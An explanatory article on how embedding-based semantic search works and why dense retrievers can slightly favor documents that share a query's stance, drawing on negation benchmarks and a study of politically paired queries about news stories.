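# How embedding-based search can favor documents that agree with the query

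## How semantic search works and what it means for a result to confirm a belief

Semantic search finds documents by meaning, whereas keyword search looks for the words of the query. It turns the query and every document into long lists of numbers, then returns the documents whose lists are most similar to the query's. Web search, recommendation services and AI assistants that look things up all use it, partly because it can find a page about "pay floors" for someone who typed "minimum wage". But two texts can be similar in the side they take as well as in their subject, so ranking by similarity may favor documents that agree with what the query assumes.

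### From a question to a ranking

When someone searches "Does raising the minimum wage destroy jobs?", a neural network converts the query into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that works like a set of coordinates. OpenAI's developer guide, *Vector embeddings*, gives a default length of 1,536 numbers for the smaller of two models and 3,072 for the larger. The network is trained to give related texts vectors that are close together. The search service has already run every document through the network and stored the vectors, so it only needs to convert the query. A search model that embeds queries and documents separately is called a dense retriever.

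The retriever now needs a measure of closeness. The usual one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the query vector q and a document vector d:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The dot product q · d multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, while ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are the lengths of the vectors. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, two at right angles score 0, and two that point opposite ways score −1. In two dimensions, a query at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 against a document at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.60 against one at (0, 1). Many systems scale every vector to length 1 beforehand, so they only need to compute the dot product. OpenAI does this, and so does the dense retriever in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), which uses 1,024 numbers per text.

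Finally, the retriever sorts the documents by score and returns the top k, where k is often five or ten. If k is ten, the reader never sees the document ranked eleventh. Checking every vector in a large collection takes too long, so dense systems generally use an index that finds most of the nearest vectors without doing so, as Velev and Spitz (2026) explain in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*. The retriever doesn't score stance, the side a text takes on a claim, separately. Whatever the embedding captures of stance goes into the same number as the topic.

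The standard point of comparison is BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s that uses no embeddings. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive the weight that each query word earns when it occurs in a document:

weight = idf × tf / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × dl/avdl))

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, idf is larger for words that few documents contain, and dl/avdl is the document's length relative to the average. The document's score is the sum of these weights. The constant k₁, usually between 1.2 and 2, controls how quickly the effect of repeating a word levels off. With k₁ at 1.5 and a document of average length, one mention gives the word 40% of its maximum weight, two give 57% and ten give 87%. The constant b, usually between 0.5 and 0.8, controls how much a document's length lowers its score when it is longer than average.

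For the minimum-wage query, BM25 gives a score of zero to an article that uses only the terms "pay floors" and "employment", since it shares no informative word with the query. An article saying that the minimum wage does *not* destroy jobs can score as well as one saying that it does, because the formula ignores word order and "not" is absent from the query. BM25 still isn't neutral, because the two sides of a dispute tend to use different words, and a query containing "destroy" favors articles that use it. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, found that both BM25 and dense retrievers favored the query's own political side, so BM25 can't serve as an unbiased baseline even though it doesn't use embeddings.

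Dense retrieval has spread because the best models find more of what people need. On BEIR, a collection of varied search tests, Velev and Spitz measured a score of 0.427 for BM25, a keyword-based method, and 0.612 for the strongest dense model, where 1 is a perfect ordering of the first ten results. Some dense models do worse than BM25, including DPR, an early one that scored 0.251. BM25 was the fastest of the 33 systems at 28 milliseconds per query, while dense retrievers that use large generative language models averaged 154 milliseconds.

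### What happens to the results

Many systems add a reranker, a second model that processes the query and a candidate document together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes how this lets the model relate individual words of the query to individual words of the document, whereas a dense retriever only compares two vectors computed separately. A reranker has no document vectors to store in advance, so it needs a full pass through the network for every pair. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the typical candidate set at 20 to 100 documents. A reranker might well separate "destroys jobs" from "does not destroy jobs" more reliably, but it can only reorder the documents it receives, so it cannot recover opposing studies that the first search missed.

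In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software puts the top-k passages in a language model's prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer from them. This gives the model facts that it did not learn in training or that have changed since. It also hides the selection from the user, who may see one paragraph about the minimum wage instead of a results page with ten headlines to compare.

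A search agent runs the search itself. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes its behavior as a loop with three possible actions: search, open a page, or stop. Each search returns k results with a title, an address and a short snippet. The agent picks what to open, writes its next query based on what it has found, and eventually answers. *SearchSwarm* (2026) touches on a circularity in this process. Search is the model's main way to get current information, but writing an effective query takes some familiarity with the subject around the answer, so the agent has to guess a little before it searches.

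### Topic, stance, truth and quality

A similarity score does not distinguish between a document's topic, stance, truth and quality. Topic is what the document is about. Stance is whether it supports, opposes or is neutral toward a particular claim, here the claim that raising the minimum wage destroys jobs. Truth is whether its statements are correct, and quality is how good its evidence and reasoning are.

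Tang and colleagues wrote pairs of politically opposed queries about the same news stories. One pair shows that a document's topic, stance, accuracy and quality need not go together. Both queries cite a US Congressional Budget Office estimate of the effects of a $10.10 federal minimum wage, but the left-leaning query mentions nearly a million people lifted from poverty, and the right-leaning query mentions about 500,000 lost job opportunities. Articles built on either figure could be on topic and faithful to the report while supporting opposite positions. A leaflet that inflated the losses to five million would match the right-leaning query in topic and stance and still be false. An unsourced blog post might reach the correct conclusion by luck. A careful review of the research that gives no verdict could be the best document in the collection and not closely resemble either query.

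In older search theory, Robertson and Zaragoza define relevance by the user's information need. They treat the query as a representation of that need, "not necessarily very good or very complete", and don't assume that relevance is a matter of topic. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of results that match the topic but not the need. A user wants an essay against stricter animal protection by African governments, but the retriever returns articles in favor of it.

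Another of Robertson and Zaragoza's assumptions matters more for one-sided results. They assume that each document's relevance can be assessed without looking at the other documents, though they admit this is arguable. Cosine ranking also scores each document separately. Ten relevant articles can therefore all rank highly while making the same case, because no step of the ranking checks whether the tenth adds anything to the first nine.

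One-sided results are sometimes accurate. If someone asks whether smoking causes lung cancer, a page of documents that all answer yes reflects the evidence. Counting the documents on each side of a single results page therefore can't show whether the search favors agreement. To test for that, we can word the same question from opposite sides and compare the results. The effect of the minimum wage on jobs is the same whoever asks, so if the results differ between a query that assumes it reduces employment and one that assumes it doesn't, the wording caused the difference.

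### Stance matching and fixed skew

Suppose two people search a collection that holds one document supporting the job-loss claim and one opposing it. One person's query asserts the claim and the other's denies it. The scores below are invented.

| Query | Supporting document | Opposing document | Supporting document's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Raising the minimum wage destroys jobs" | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
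| "Raising the minimum wage does not destroy jobs" | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.02 |

The supporting document scores higher for both queries. This is fixed skew, a lean toward one side whatever stance the query takes. But the document's lead shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 when the query changes sides. This shift toward the query's own side, with the topic unchanged, is stance matching. The average of the two leads, 0.03, measures the fixed skew, and the difference between them, 0.02, measures the stance matching. A retriever with only fixed skew would give the supporting document a lead of 0.03 for both queries. With only stance matching, the leads would be 0.01 and −0.01, so each person would see the document that agrees with them ranked first.

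Both people in the table see the same document first, but stance matching of this size can still change which documents they see, depending on where the list ends. If the cut-off for the top ten falls at 0.765, the opposing document is excluded under the first query, where it scores 0.76, and included under the second, where it scores 0.77. The person who believes in job losses doesn't see the counterargument, while the person who doubts them sees both documents. How much a gap of 0.02 matters depends on how many other documents score close to the cut-off.

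A single pair of documents is weak evidence, since the supporting one may be better written or closer to the topic, so experiments average over many pairs. They often count documents in the top-k results instead of comparing raw scores. Tang and colleagues define the lean of a result list as the number of right-leaning articles minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by k. If a right-leaning query returned five right, three left and two center articles, its lean would be +0.2. If the matching left-leaning query returned four articles from each side, its lean would be 0. The difference between the two values, 0.2, is the stance matching, and their midpoint, +0.1, is the fixed skew. These labels describe political lean, which is only a stand-in for stance, since a conservative newspaper can run an article that finds no job losses.

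This arithmetic also means that a test with only neutral queries can provide evidence of fixed skew but not of stance matching, which requires varying the query's stance. Zhao and colleagues found that neutral queries retrieved more supporting than opposing documents from a balanced collection, which is evidence of fixed skew.

Stance matching is not an error in itself. Someone who types "studies that found no job losses from minimum wage increases" has asked for one side and should get it. It becomes a problem when the query's wording favors one side but the person didn't mean to ask for only that side. Tang and colleagues similarly say that tailoring results to a user is not inherently harmful, but that political results that keep confirming the user's existing lean can deepen polarization.

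### Whose belief a result confirms

The belief that a result confirms is most obviously that of the person asking. The question "Why does raising the minimum wage destroy jobs?" presupposes, or takes for granted, that raising the minimum wage destroys jobs. Word choice and emphasis can convey a belief less openly. The belief enters the search through the query and appears in the results as stance matching.

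A retriever can favor a particular answer even when the query doesn't suggest one. Many retrievers start as language models that have absorbed facts from their training text. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, argue that such a model may search for the answer it already associates with a question. Asked for the most popular programming language, it may favor passages that name the language it learned over a newer passage that names another. The favored passage may be out of date, or may mention the expected language while discussing something other than popularity. Because the association exists before anyone types a query, the bias should appear mainly as fixed skew. Their experiments detected the bias in eight retrievers, but tested factual answers rather than the sides of a policy dispute.

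A search agent adds its working hypothesis, the answer it currently favors, to its queries. The hypothesis may come from the user or from the first few results. An agent that starts to suspect job losses might next search for "minimum wage job losses evidence", and stance matching in the retriever then favors documents that agree with a belief the user never held. *Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that follow one direction before comparing the alternatives, after which further searches tend to reinforce it.

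An agent may hold on to a wrong belief even when the retriever returns documents that contradict it. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave agents a wrong hypothesis in fictional worlds with known answers. They checked whether a search returned any documents supporting the correct answer, whether the agent opened them, and whether its final answer was right. Different models failed at different steps, and some answered incorrectly even after opening a document that supported the correct answer.

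Bias can enter at almost any point between question and answer. The query's wording may be slanted, for example by using "destroy" instead of "affect". The embedding may place two texts close together because they take the same side, and training may have made the retriever favor certain answers. The document collection may contain more articles on one side, so that even an unbiased retriever returns more of them. The person or model reading the results may also skip those they disagree with, or open them and give them little weight.

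Tang and colleagues, drawing on work by Kim and colleagues, note that the collection, the embeddings and the answering model each have a bias, and that the bias of the whole system is not simply the sum of the three. To isolate the retriever's contribution, they searched about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles on each story.

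## How an embedding represents topic and stance

Developers train an embedding network on pairs of texts that belong together, mostly questions with passages that answer them, without labeling topic or stance. They adjust the network until each question's vector is closer to the vector of its own passage than to those of other passages. How well the vectors separate the two sides of a dispute therefore depends on which other passages developers use for comparison.

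### What the training rewards

Each adjustment lowers a loss, a number that is high when the network scores passages badly. The usual loss for dense retrievers is InfoNCE. For a query q, its right passage p⁺ and a set of wrong passages pᵢ, known as negatives, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(s(q, p⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(q, p⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s(q, pᵢ)/τ) ) ]

Here s is the similarity between two vectors, such as their cosine. The exponential makes every score positive and magnifies the differences between scores, and a smaller value of the constant τ, called the temperature, magnifies them more. The fraction is the right passage's share of the total, between 0 and 1. The negative logarithm makes the loss near 0 when this share is near 1 and large when it is small, so the loss falls when the right passage's score rises or a wrong passage's score drops.

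Training software usually doesn't need to search for the wrong passages, because it handles queries in batches. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that, in a batch of B queries, the passages belonging to the other B − 1 queries serve as each query's negatives. For a question about the minimum wage, those might be passages about volcanoes, tax forms and football.

As an invented example, suppose the right passage argues that raising the minimum wage destroys jobs and scores 0.80, while 99 random passages score 0.20 each and τ is 0.05. The loss is about 0.0006, so training on this query barely changes the network. An article arguing the opposite could score 0.78 or even 0.85 without changing the loss, because it isn't in the formula. If the batch included that article with a score of 0.78, the loss would rise to about 0.51, and nearly all the gradient from the negatives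 would come from that article.

*Embedding And Clustering Your Data Can Improve Contrastive Pretraining* (2024) shows that the InfoNCE loss is roughly the highest score among the candidates minus the score of the right passage, so the hardest negatives largely determine the loss. The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) reports that the chance of drawing an informative negative at random is close to zero, because such passages are few and the collection is huge. For example, if 20 passages in a million argue the other side of the minimum-wage question, a random batch of 1,000 contains one of them about 2% of the time. With random negatives, getting the topic right is therefore nearly enough to keep the loss low.

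Developers often add hard negatives to the training data, which are passages that resemble the right one but are wrong. According to *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), these force the model to learn finer distinctions than easy negatives do. They help the model distinguish stance only if they differ in stance from the right passage, and for many questions developers shouldn't use opposing passages as negatives. "Does raising the minimum wage destroy jobs?" is a neutral question, so a good search returns articles on both sides. Marking one side as wrong would teach the model to favor the other. A general search tool should therefore, to some extent, place opposing articles close together.

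### Why opposite claims lie close together

"The minimum wage is good for workers" and "The minimum wage is bad for workers" differ by only one word. Language models also represent "good" and "bad" more similarly than one might expect, because they learn from the contexts in which words occur, and these two words occur in much the same contexts.

Contrastive training does little to correct this. Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* that it pushes texts with different content apart, whereas a statement and its negation have nearly the same content but opposite meanings. They also mention that negation is scarce in common training text, but note that language models trained on enormous crawled collections have similar trouble.

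As a simplified example, suppose that 90% of a vector's squared length encodes topic and 10% encodes stance. Two texts on the same topic have a cosine of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 if they take the same stance and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 if their stances are completely opposed. Two texts that share a stance but have unrelated topics have a cosine of only 0.1. An on-topic article that disagrees with the query therefore scores slightly lower than one that agrees, but much higher than anything off topic.

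The vector does contain information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured how adding "not" before a concept changes its text embedding in models that match captions with images. The embedding moved by 31% of its length, in a broadly similar direction for different concepts (the average cosine between the shifts was 0.62). Comparing whole vectors makes poor use of that shift. The paper tested these models on bare phrases, so the figures may not carry over to article search.

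If the choice of negatives is part of the explanation, models trained on contradictions should do better, and some evidence suggests they do. Petcu and colleagues tested 20 models on negation, and among the dense retrievers that encode each text as a single vector, only Sentence-T5 did well. Its training data came from natural language inference, a task in which each pair of sentences is labeled as agreeing, contradicting or neither. Zhao and colleagues also found that their best retriever at recognizing a requested perspective was trained on such data. It averaged 44.3% on their measure, slightly above the 41.8% for a version without that training.

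### How well retrievers handle negation

The standard test of how search systems handle negation is *NevIR* (2023), a set of nearly identical passage pairs that differ by a negation, such as "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked". Crowdworkers wrote one question for each passage. A system gets a pair right only if it ranks the correct passage first for both questions.

Tossing a coin for each question would pass 25% of the pairs. A retriever that ignored the negation and always put the same passage first would get one question wrong in every pair, and so pass none. Dense retrievers in the original study scored below chance, and even the rerankers scored only slightly above it.

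*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer systems. The table shows some of its results, plus results for two dense retrievers, E5 and BGE-Large, from *NSFL* (2026), which proposes a way to add logical operators to embedding search.

| System | Type | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Word matching | 2.0% |
| DPR | Dense retriever | 6.5% |
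| E5-base-v2 | Dense retriever | 19.1% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Dense retriever | 22.6% |
| Random order | | 25.0% |
| BGE-Large-v1.5 | Dense retriever | 25.6% |
| GritLM-7B | Dense retriever | 39.0% |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | Reranker | 43.5% |
| jina-reranker-v2-base-multilingual | Reranker | 65.2% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | Language model used as reranker | 77.3% |

Systems that process the query and passages together do best, as expected if the weakness comes from compressing each text into one vector. But GritLM does much better than most other retrievers that use a single vector per text. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since several other retrievers built on language models of about seven billion parameters scored between 13% and 20%.

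NevIR gives each system just two passages. Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, put the pairs back into a collection of 2,081 passages and searched it with a mixture of dense, learned word-based and BM25 retrieval. The mixture passed 10.8% of the pairs. The right passage had an average rank of 4.0, and the other passage in the pair had an average rank of 4.2. Both reached the top ten in 2,547 of 2,736 searches, so a reader of ten results would usually have seen both, in more or less arbitrary order.

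Reranking the top 20 greatly improved the pass rate, to 59.0% with a language model, Qwen3-14B, and to 43.4% with a BGE reranker. Even Qwen gave the two passages the same grade in 27% of cases, usually the highest, so their order depended on the original search scores. Some of these ties may be reasonable. Bian and colleagues had people review 76 of the questions, and the reviewers judged the two passages equally good for 19, so a perfect score may not be a sensible target.

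The newest benchmark uses full documents and many more pairs. For *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model reverse one claim in a document without changing the rest, producing about 63,000 pairs of original and edited documents. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 58% of pairs and a recent Jina model did so in 56%. Reversing a claim typically changed the score very little, with a median difference of about 0.01 or less between the two versions.

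BM25 preferred the original in 84% of those pairs, and Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that it separates the versions far better. However, inserting a "not" can lower a document's BM25 score just by making the document longer, so this result doesn't show that BM25 handles negation better. On NevIR, where the document ranking must reverse when the question does, the similar formula TF-IDF passed 2% of pairs.

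Training on negation improves the scores but weakens general search. Van den Elsen and colleagues trained one dense retriever on NevIR examples and raised its pass rate from 11% to 50%, but its score on MS MARCO, a general search test, dropped to 0.06 out of 1. When they stopped training at a point chosen to balance the two tests, the pass rate was 49% and the MS MARCO score was 0.20. The improvement also did not carry over to ExcluIR, a benchmark of requests such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?"

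A text can support a claim while containing a negation, however, or oppose it without one. *STANCY* (Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) gives examples from debate websites. "Chess is currently not an Olympic sport, but it should be" contains a "not" and supports the claim that chess must be at the Olympics. "Olympic sports are supposed to be physical" opposes the same claim without any negation, and recognizing this requires knowing that chess isn't physical. Real articles on opposite sides also cite different studies, quote different people and dwell on different consequences, so an embedding may separate two opposing editorials more easily than "locked" and "unlocked". Negation benchmarks show that reversing a claim alone moves a vector very little, but they don't measure how far apart the vectors of real opposing articles are.

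### Topic, stance and noise in one score

It helps to write the similarity score as a sum:

score(q, d) = topic(q, d) + stance(q, d) + noise(q, d)

The topic part is large when the query and the document are about the same subject. The stance part is positive when they take the same side and negative when they take opposite sides. Noise is everything else, such as length, style, and vocabulary unrelated to the dispute.

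The 90/10 picture above is a simplification because it assumes that topic and stance occupy separate directions at right angles, so that the dot product splits exactly into a topic term and a stance term. Training does not guarantee this separation. The direction that distinguishes supporters from opponents of a minimum wage may differ from the one for nuclear power, and some documents take a side only through the aspects of a topic that they cover. The sum is still useful because it shows that topic and stance contribute to a single score, where a difference in one can offset a difference in the other.

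It also makes sense of the below-chance scores on NevIR. Let D be the first passage's lead over the second regardless of the question, and let m be the change in that lead from matching the question's polarity. The first passage leads by D + m under the first question and by D − m under the second. The retriever passes only if m is larger than the absolute value of D. In the earlier example of two minimum-wage documents, the leads of 0.04 and 0.02 give D = 0.03 and m = 0.01, so the retriever would fail even though its scores shift toward each query's side.

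*NSFL* reports figures that reveal such hidden shifts. BGE-Large answered 61.1% of individual questions correctly and passed 25.6% of pairs, so it must have ranked the same passage first for both questions in about 71% of pairs and gotten both questions wrong in about 3%. When the order changed with the question, it changed in the right direction almost eight times as often as in the wrong one. For E5, the ratio is about five to one. Both models respond to negation, but usually too weakly to overturn D.

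*NSFL* uses this by doubling a passage's score under the negated question and subtracting its score under the question without the negation. In the notation above, the lead changes from D − m to 2(D − m) − (D + m) = D − 3m, so the effect of the negation triples while D stays the same. BGE-Large's pass rate rose to 50.8% and E5's to 43.8%. The method requires both wordings of the question, which a search engine doesn't normally have.

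### Why a weak preference can matter

Retrievers often fail to return documents on the side a user explicitly requests, yet Tang and colleagues found that retrievers favor documents on the query's political side. These findings may seem to conflict.

Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested explicit requests. Each query joined an instruction, such as finding arguments that attack a claim, to the claim itself. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on topic but took the wrong side. Deleting a stance word like "supporting" or "attacking" from the query changed the similarity to wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average, and about three quarters of the model's sensitivity to individual words came from the claim and not from the instruction. (Training for stance can change this, as a later section describes.)

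The wording of such queries explains part of the conflict. A request for arguments against "the minimum wage helps workers" contains that claim, and the claim resembles articles that agree with it. A retriever that matches the claim but not the instruction will favor supporting documents because it favors the side expressed in the query's text. The same may be true of the neutral queries of Zhao and colleagues, for which supporting documents made up roughly 55% to 66% of the successful results. These queries asked for no particular side but still stated a claim, such as that schools should allow military recruitment. The tilt toward supporting documents could therefore reflect stance matching as well as a fixed skew.

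Topic determines which few hundred of a million documents could rank near the top. The topic parts of their scores are similar, so stance can still affect which of them rank highest, even though it contributes only a tiny part of each score.

A hypothetical example can illustrate the size of the effect. In this example, half of the on-topic documents share the query's stance. Scores are normally distributed, and the documents that share the query's stance get a small bonus, measured in standard deviations of the scores within each side. These assumptions are not based on measurements of a real retriever.

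| Bonus for the query's side | Same-side document wins in a random pair | Same-side share of the top 5% | Same-side share of the top 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 64% | 74% | 81% |

With a bonus of 0.1, the retriever puts the same-side document first in only 53% of random pairs, which would be little better than guessing on a test of obedience. Yet same-side documents make up 57% of the top 0.5% of results. With a bonus of 0.5, the retriever still puts the opposing document first in more than a third of random pairs, but same-side documents take about eight of the top ten places in a pool of 2,000.

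The share of same-side documents grows toward the top because the two distributions differ most, in relative terms, in their tails. Let b be the bonus and x a document's score, in standard deviations above the midpoint between the two groups. The ratio of same-side documents to others at that score is exp(b·x). If b is 0.5, the ratio is 1 at the midpoint, 2.7 at two standard deviations and 4.5 at three. A short results list contains only the highest-scoring documents, where the ratio is largest.

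The effect of the bonus depends on its size relative to the spread of scores among on-topic documents. If those scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, a difference of 0.01 on the cosine scale of −1 to 1 is a bonus of 0.2 standard deviations. The effect should therefore be stronger for narrow topics with many equally relevant articles, and weaker where a few documents clearly answer the question best. The assumption that scores follow a normal curve also matters. If the scores had an exponential upper tail, the same-side share would be constant within it, and shorter lists would be no more one-sided than longer ones.

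### Where the bonus could come from

Nothing so far explains why same-side documents should get a bonus at all. There are at least three candidates, and they can operate together.

The simplest explanation for why search favors documents that agree with the query is that they use the same words, as when a query containing "destroy" matches articles that use it. If this is the cause, replacing the loaded words in a query with neutral ones should remove most of the effect. BM25, which ranks documents by the query words they contain, should also show the effect about as strongly as dense retrievers do.

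Tang and colleagues tried to remove the influence of words statistically. They scored each word by how much more often one side's queries used it, added up the scores in each query, and estimated how much of the gap between left and right queries would remain if the sums were equal. For their paired queries, most of it remained, which they take as a sign that something besides vocabulary contributes to the gap. But BM25 matches only words, and its gap fell only from 0.043 to 0.038 under the same control. The control evidently leaves much of the influence of words in place, perhaps because two queries can have equal totals but contain different partisan terms. So a gap that remains in a dense retriever after this control could still come from vocabulary.

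A broader possible explanation is shared framing, where the query and the article emphasize the same aspect of an issue, such as fairness or economic cost. Someone who favors a higher minimum wage may ask about inequality, and an opponent may ask about small businesses. Each then gets articles that lean their way because those articles cover the same aspect, even if the retriever has no preference between sides. One can test this by writing queries for every combination of frame and stance. If framing is responsible, an opponent's query about fairness should retrieve the same articles as a supporter's query about fairness. Tang and colleagues built their 3,723 query pairs so that both queries in a pair shared a story and a frame, and the results still shifted toward the query's side. Differences in the choice of frame therefore can't be the whole cause, although two queries about fairness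 can still emphasize different things about it.

The remaining possible cause is the training pairs. People often ask questions that presuppose a claim, such as "Why does X cause Y?", and the passage that answers such a question usually begins by stating that X causes Y. If many training pairs look like this, InfoNCE will pull these questions toward passages that restate the claim. A passage explaining that X does *not* cause Y may be the better answer, but it would seldom be labeled as the correct one in the training data.

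A useful test is to compare two queries that differ by one word, such as "Why does raising the minimum wage destroy jobs?" and "Does raising the minimum wage destroy jobs?" They have the same informative words and the same frame. BM25 should rank documents almost identically for both. If a dense retriever returns more articles that agree with the claim for the "why" version, loaded vocabulary and framing can't easily explain the difference. That result wouldn't prove that the training pairs are responsible, because a "why" question is a request for an explanation, and documents that explain a claim usually assume it is true.

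To test whether the training pairs create the bonus for agreement, researchers could train two copies of the same network on the same questions. One copy would learn from passages that accept each question's presupposition, and the other from equally relevant passages that correct the false presuppositions. If the training pairs create the bonus, it should be much smaller in the second copy. Comparing one network before and after its retrieval training would take less work but be less conclusive, since that training changes many things at once.

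The existing paired queries can't replace such an experiment. A language model wrote them, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that it may have put more presuppositions into one side's queries than the other's. Matching the frames doesn't remove that difference. They also recovered a query's political lean from its embedding, but this doesn't prove that the ranking depends on that information. Avigad and colleagues found that retrievers keep facts from their language models, and those facts can produce fixed skew without any of these three causes.

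## Whether retrievers return documents that agree with the query

When a query changes political sides, search results tend to shift toward the new side. Tang and colleagues found this in all six search systems they tested (five dense retrievers and BM25). The shift was small. In a list of ten results, about one article changed sides for every four to nine pairs of opposing queries. In an earlier benchmark, results shifted in the same direction when researchers replaced a claim with its opposite, and the results often omitted a side that the collection contained.

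### Opposing queries about the same news story

Tang and colleagues took their balanced collection of 17,000 articles from AllSides, a website that groups coverage of the same story and labels it left, center or right.

They then sampled 1,000 stories and had a language model, GPT-5 mini, read the center article on each and list which of 15 standard frames it used, such as economics, morality or security. For each frame, the model wrote one query for a left-leaning reader and one for a right-leaning reader, with instructions to keep the sub-topic the same and invent no facts. This produced 3,723 pairs. In the economic pair about the minimum wage, the left-leaning query is about how a $10.10 minimum would benefit low-income workers, and the right-leaning query is about what it would cost employers and small businesses.

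The matching seems to have worked. The two queries in a pair had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.85, depending on the dense retriever, compared with 0.57 to 0.77 for opposing queries about the same article but with different frames.

For each query, Tang and colleagues removed the article it came from, retrieved the top ten others and calculated the list's lean:

lean(q) = (R − L) / k

Here R and L count the right-leaning and left-leaning articles, and k is 10, so the lean runs from −1 to +1. The gap for a pair is the difference between its two leans:

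gap = lean(right-leaning query) − lean(left-leaning query)

This value can range from −2 to +2, and a positive average indicates stance matching. The main analysis includes a pair only if both queries retrieved at least one other article about the story.

| Retriever | Pairs included | Average gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 2,422 | 0.027 | 0.016 to 0.038 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 2,508 | 0.023 | 0.014 to 0.033 |
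| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 1,416 | 0.025 | 0.011 to 0.038 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 2,605 | 0.023 | 0.014 to 0.032 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 2,663 | 0.045 | 0.035 to 0.054 |
| BM25 | 1,798 | 0.043 | 0.029 to 0.057 |

None of the intervals includes zero, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in a ten-article list raises R − L by 2 and the list's lean by 0.2. A gap of 0.045 is therefore equivalent to one such replacement for every 4.4 pairs, and a gap of 0.023 to one for every 8.7 pairs.

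In a list without center articles, these gaps would mean that 50.6% to 51.1% of the articles share the query's side. That is much less than the 55% to 57% produced by a bonus of 0.1 standard deviations in the earlier hypothetical example. One reason is that many of the ten articles are about other stories. When Tang and colleagues used two language models to judge which articles were on topic and calculated the lean from those alone, the gaps rose to between 0.06 and 0.09. Lists with any on-topic articles had a median of four such articles, so roughly the same number of articles changed sides, but they were a larger share of a shorter list.

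The gap also appeared at cut-offs from 5 to 100, so it doesn't depend on the choice of ten results. It was at least as large when pairs that hadn't found the right story were included.

These figures measure the political lean of sources rather than the stance of articles, so they could understate or overstate a shift in stance. If the labels matched the articles' stances three times out of four, with random errors, the measured shift would be only half the true one (0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5). But a retriever could also match the vocabulary of right-leaning outlets without favoring either position on the minimum wage, and the gap would then overstate the effect on stance. The lean of the sources can even be opposite to that of the query. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) found that right-leaning queries on live search engines returned more left-leaning sources.

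### Questions that people asked on Reddit

People may write queries differently from a language model, so Tang and colleagues repeated the test with the titles of posts from two Reddit forums, AskALiberal and AskConservatives. Because people of any politics can post in either forum, two language models classified each writer's politics from the body of the post, without the title. The researchers kept only the posts on which both models agreed, which left 1,327 liberal and 1,225 conservative questions. In one title, a writer classified as conservative began "Illegal aliens have always been subject to deportation" and asked why the government now needs the Alien Enemies Act.

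The news collection has no good answer to many of these questions. Tang and colleagues counted an article as relevant only if two language models both rated it as likely to help the person reach an answer. Only 40% of the top-ten lists for these questions contained a relevant article, and those lists had a median of two. For the paired queries, 83% of the lists contained one.

Among the relevant articles, conservative questions produced more right-leaning results than liberal ones in all six systems, with gaps ranging from 0.069 for Qwen3 to 0.195 for BM25. These gaps look much larger than the paired gaps, mainly because they come from fewer articles. OpenAI's gap of 0.136 across two articles changes R − L by about 0.27, as does a gap of 0.027 across ten articles.

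BM25's gap depends heavily on the relevance filter. It was the largest of the six among relevant articles, but only 0.009 across the full top ten. Just 3.5% of the articles BM25 returned were relevant, compared with 14.3% for OpenAI's model, possibly because a long, conversational title contains many words that also occur in unrelated articles. The irrelevant articles had no consistent lean, so someone reading the full results would see almost no political shift. The filtered estimate is imprecise, since it uses only 512 of the 2,552 questions.

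The Reddit questions are more realistic than the paired queries but provide weaker evidence about cause, because liberals and conservatives may ask about different subjects as well as take different sides. Each story has a balanced set of articles, which limits the influence of subject matter, but a list of ten may include only some of a story's articles. The paired queries avoid this problem, and they show an effect in the same direction, which is reassuring.

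### How much of the gap comes from vocabulary

The previous section mentioned a statistical attempt to remove the influence of partisan words. For the paired queries, Tang and colleagues fitted the equation

gap = α + β × (lex_R − lex_L) + error

Here lex_R and lex_L are the sums of the partisan-word scores in the right-leaning and left-leaning queries, respectively. The coefficient β measures how the gap changes with the difference between these sums, and α is the gap the equation predicts when the sums are equal.

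For the dense retrievers, α ranged from 0.018 to 0.031, and all the values differed significantly from zero. Vocabulary had a detectable effect only on OpenAI's model, where controlling for it reduced the gap from 0.045 to 0.029.

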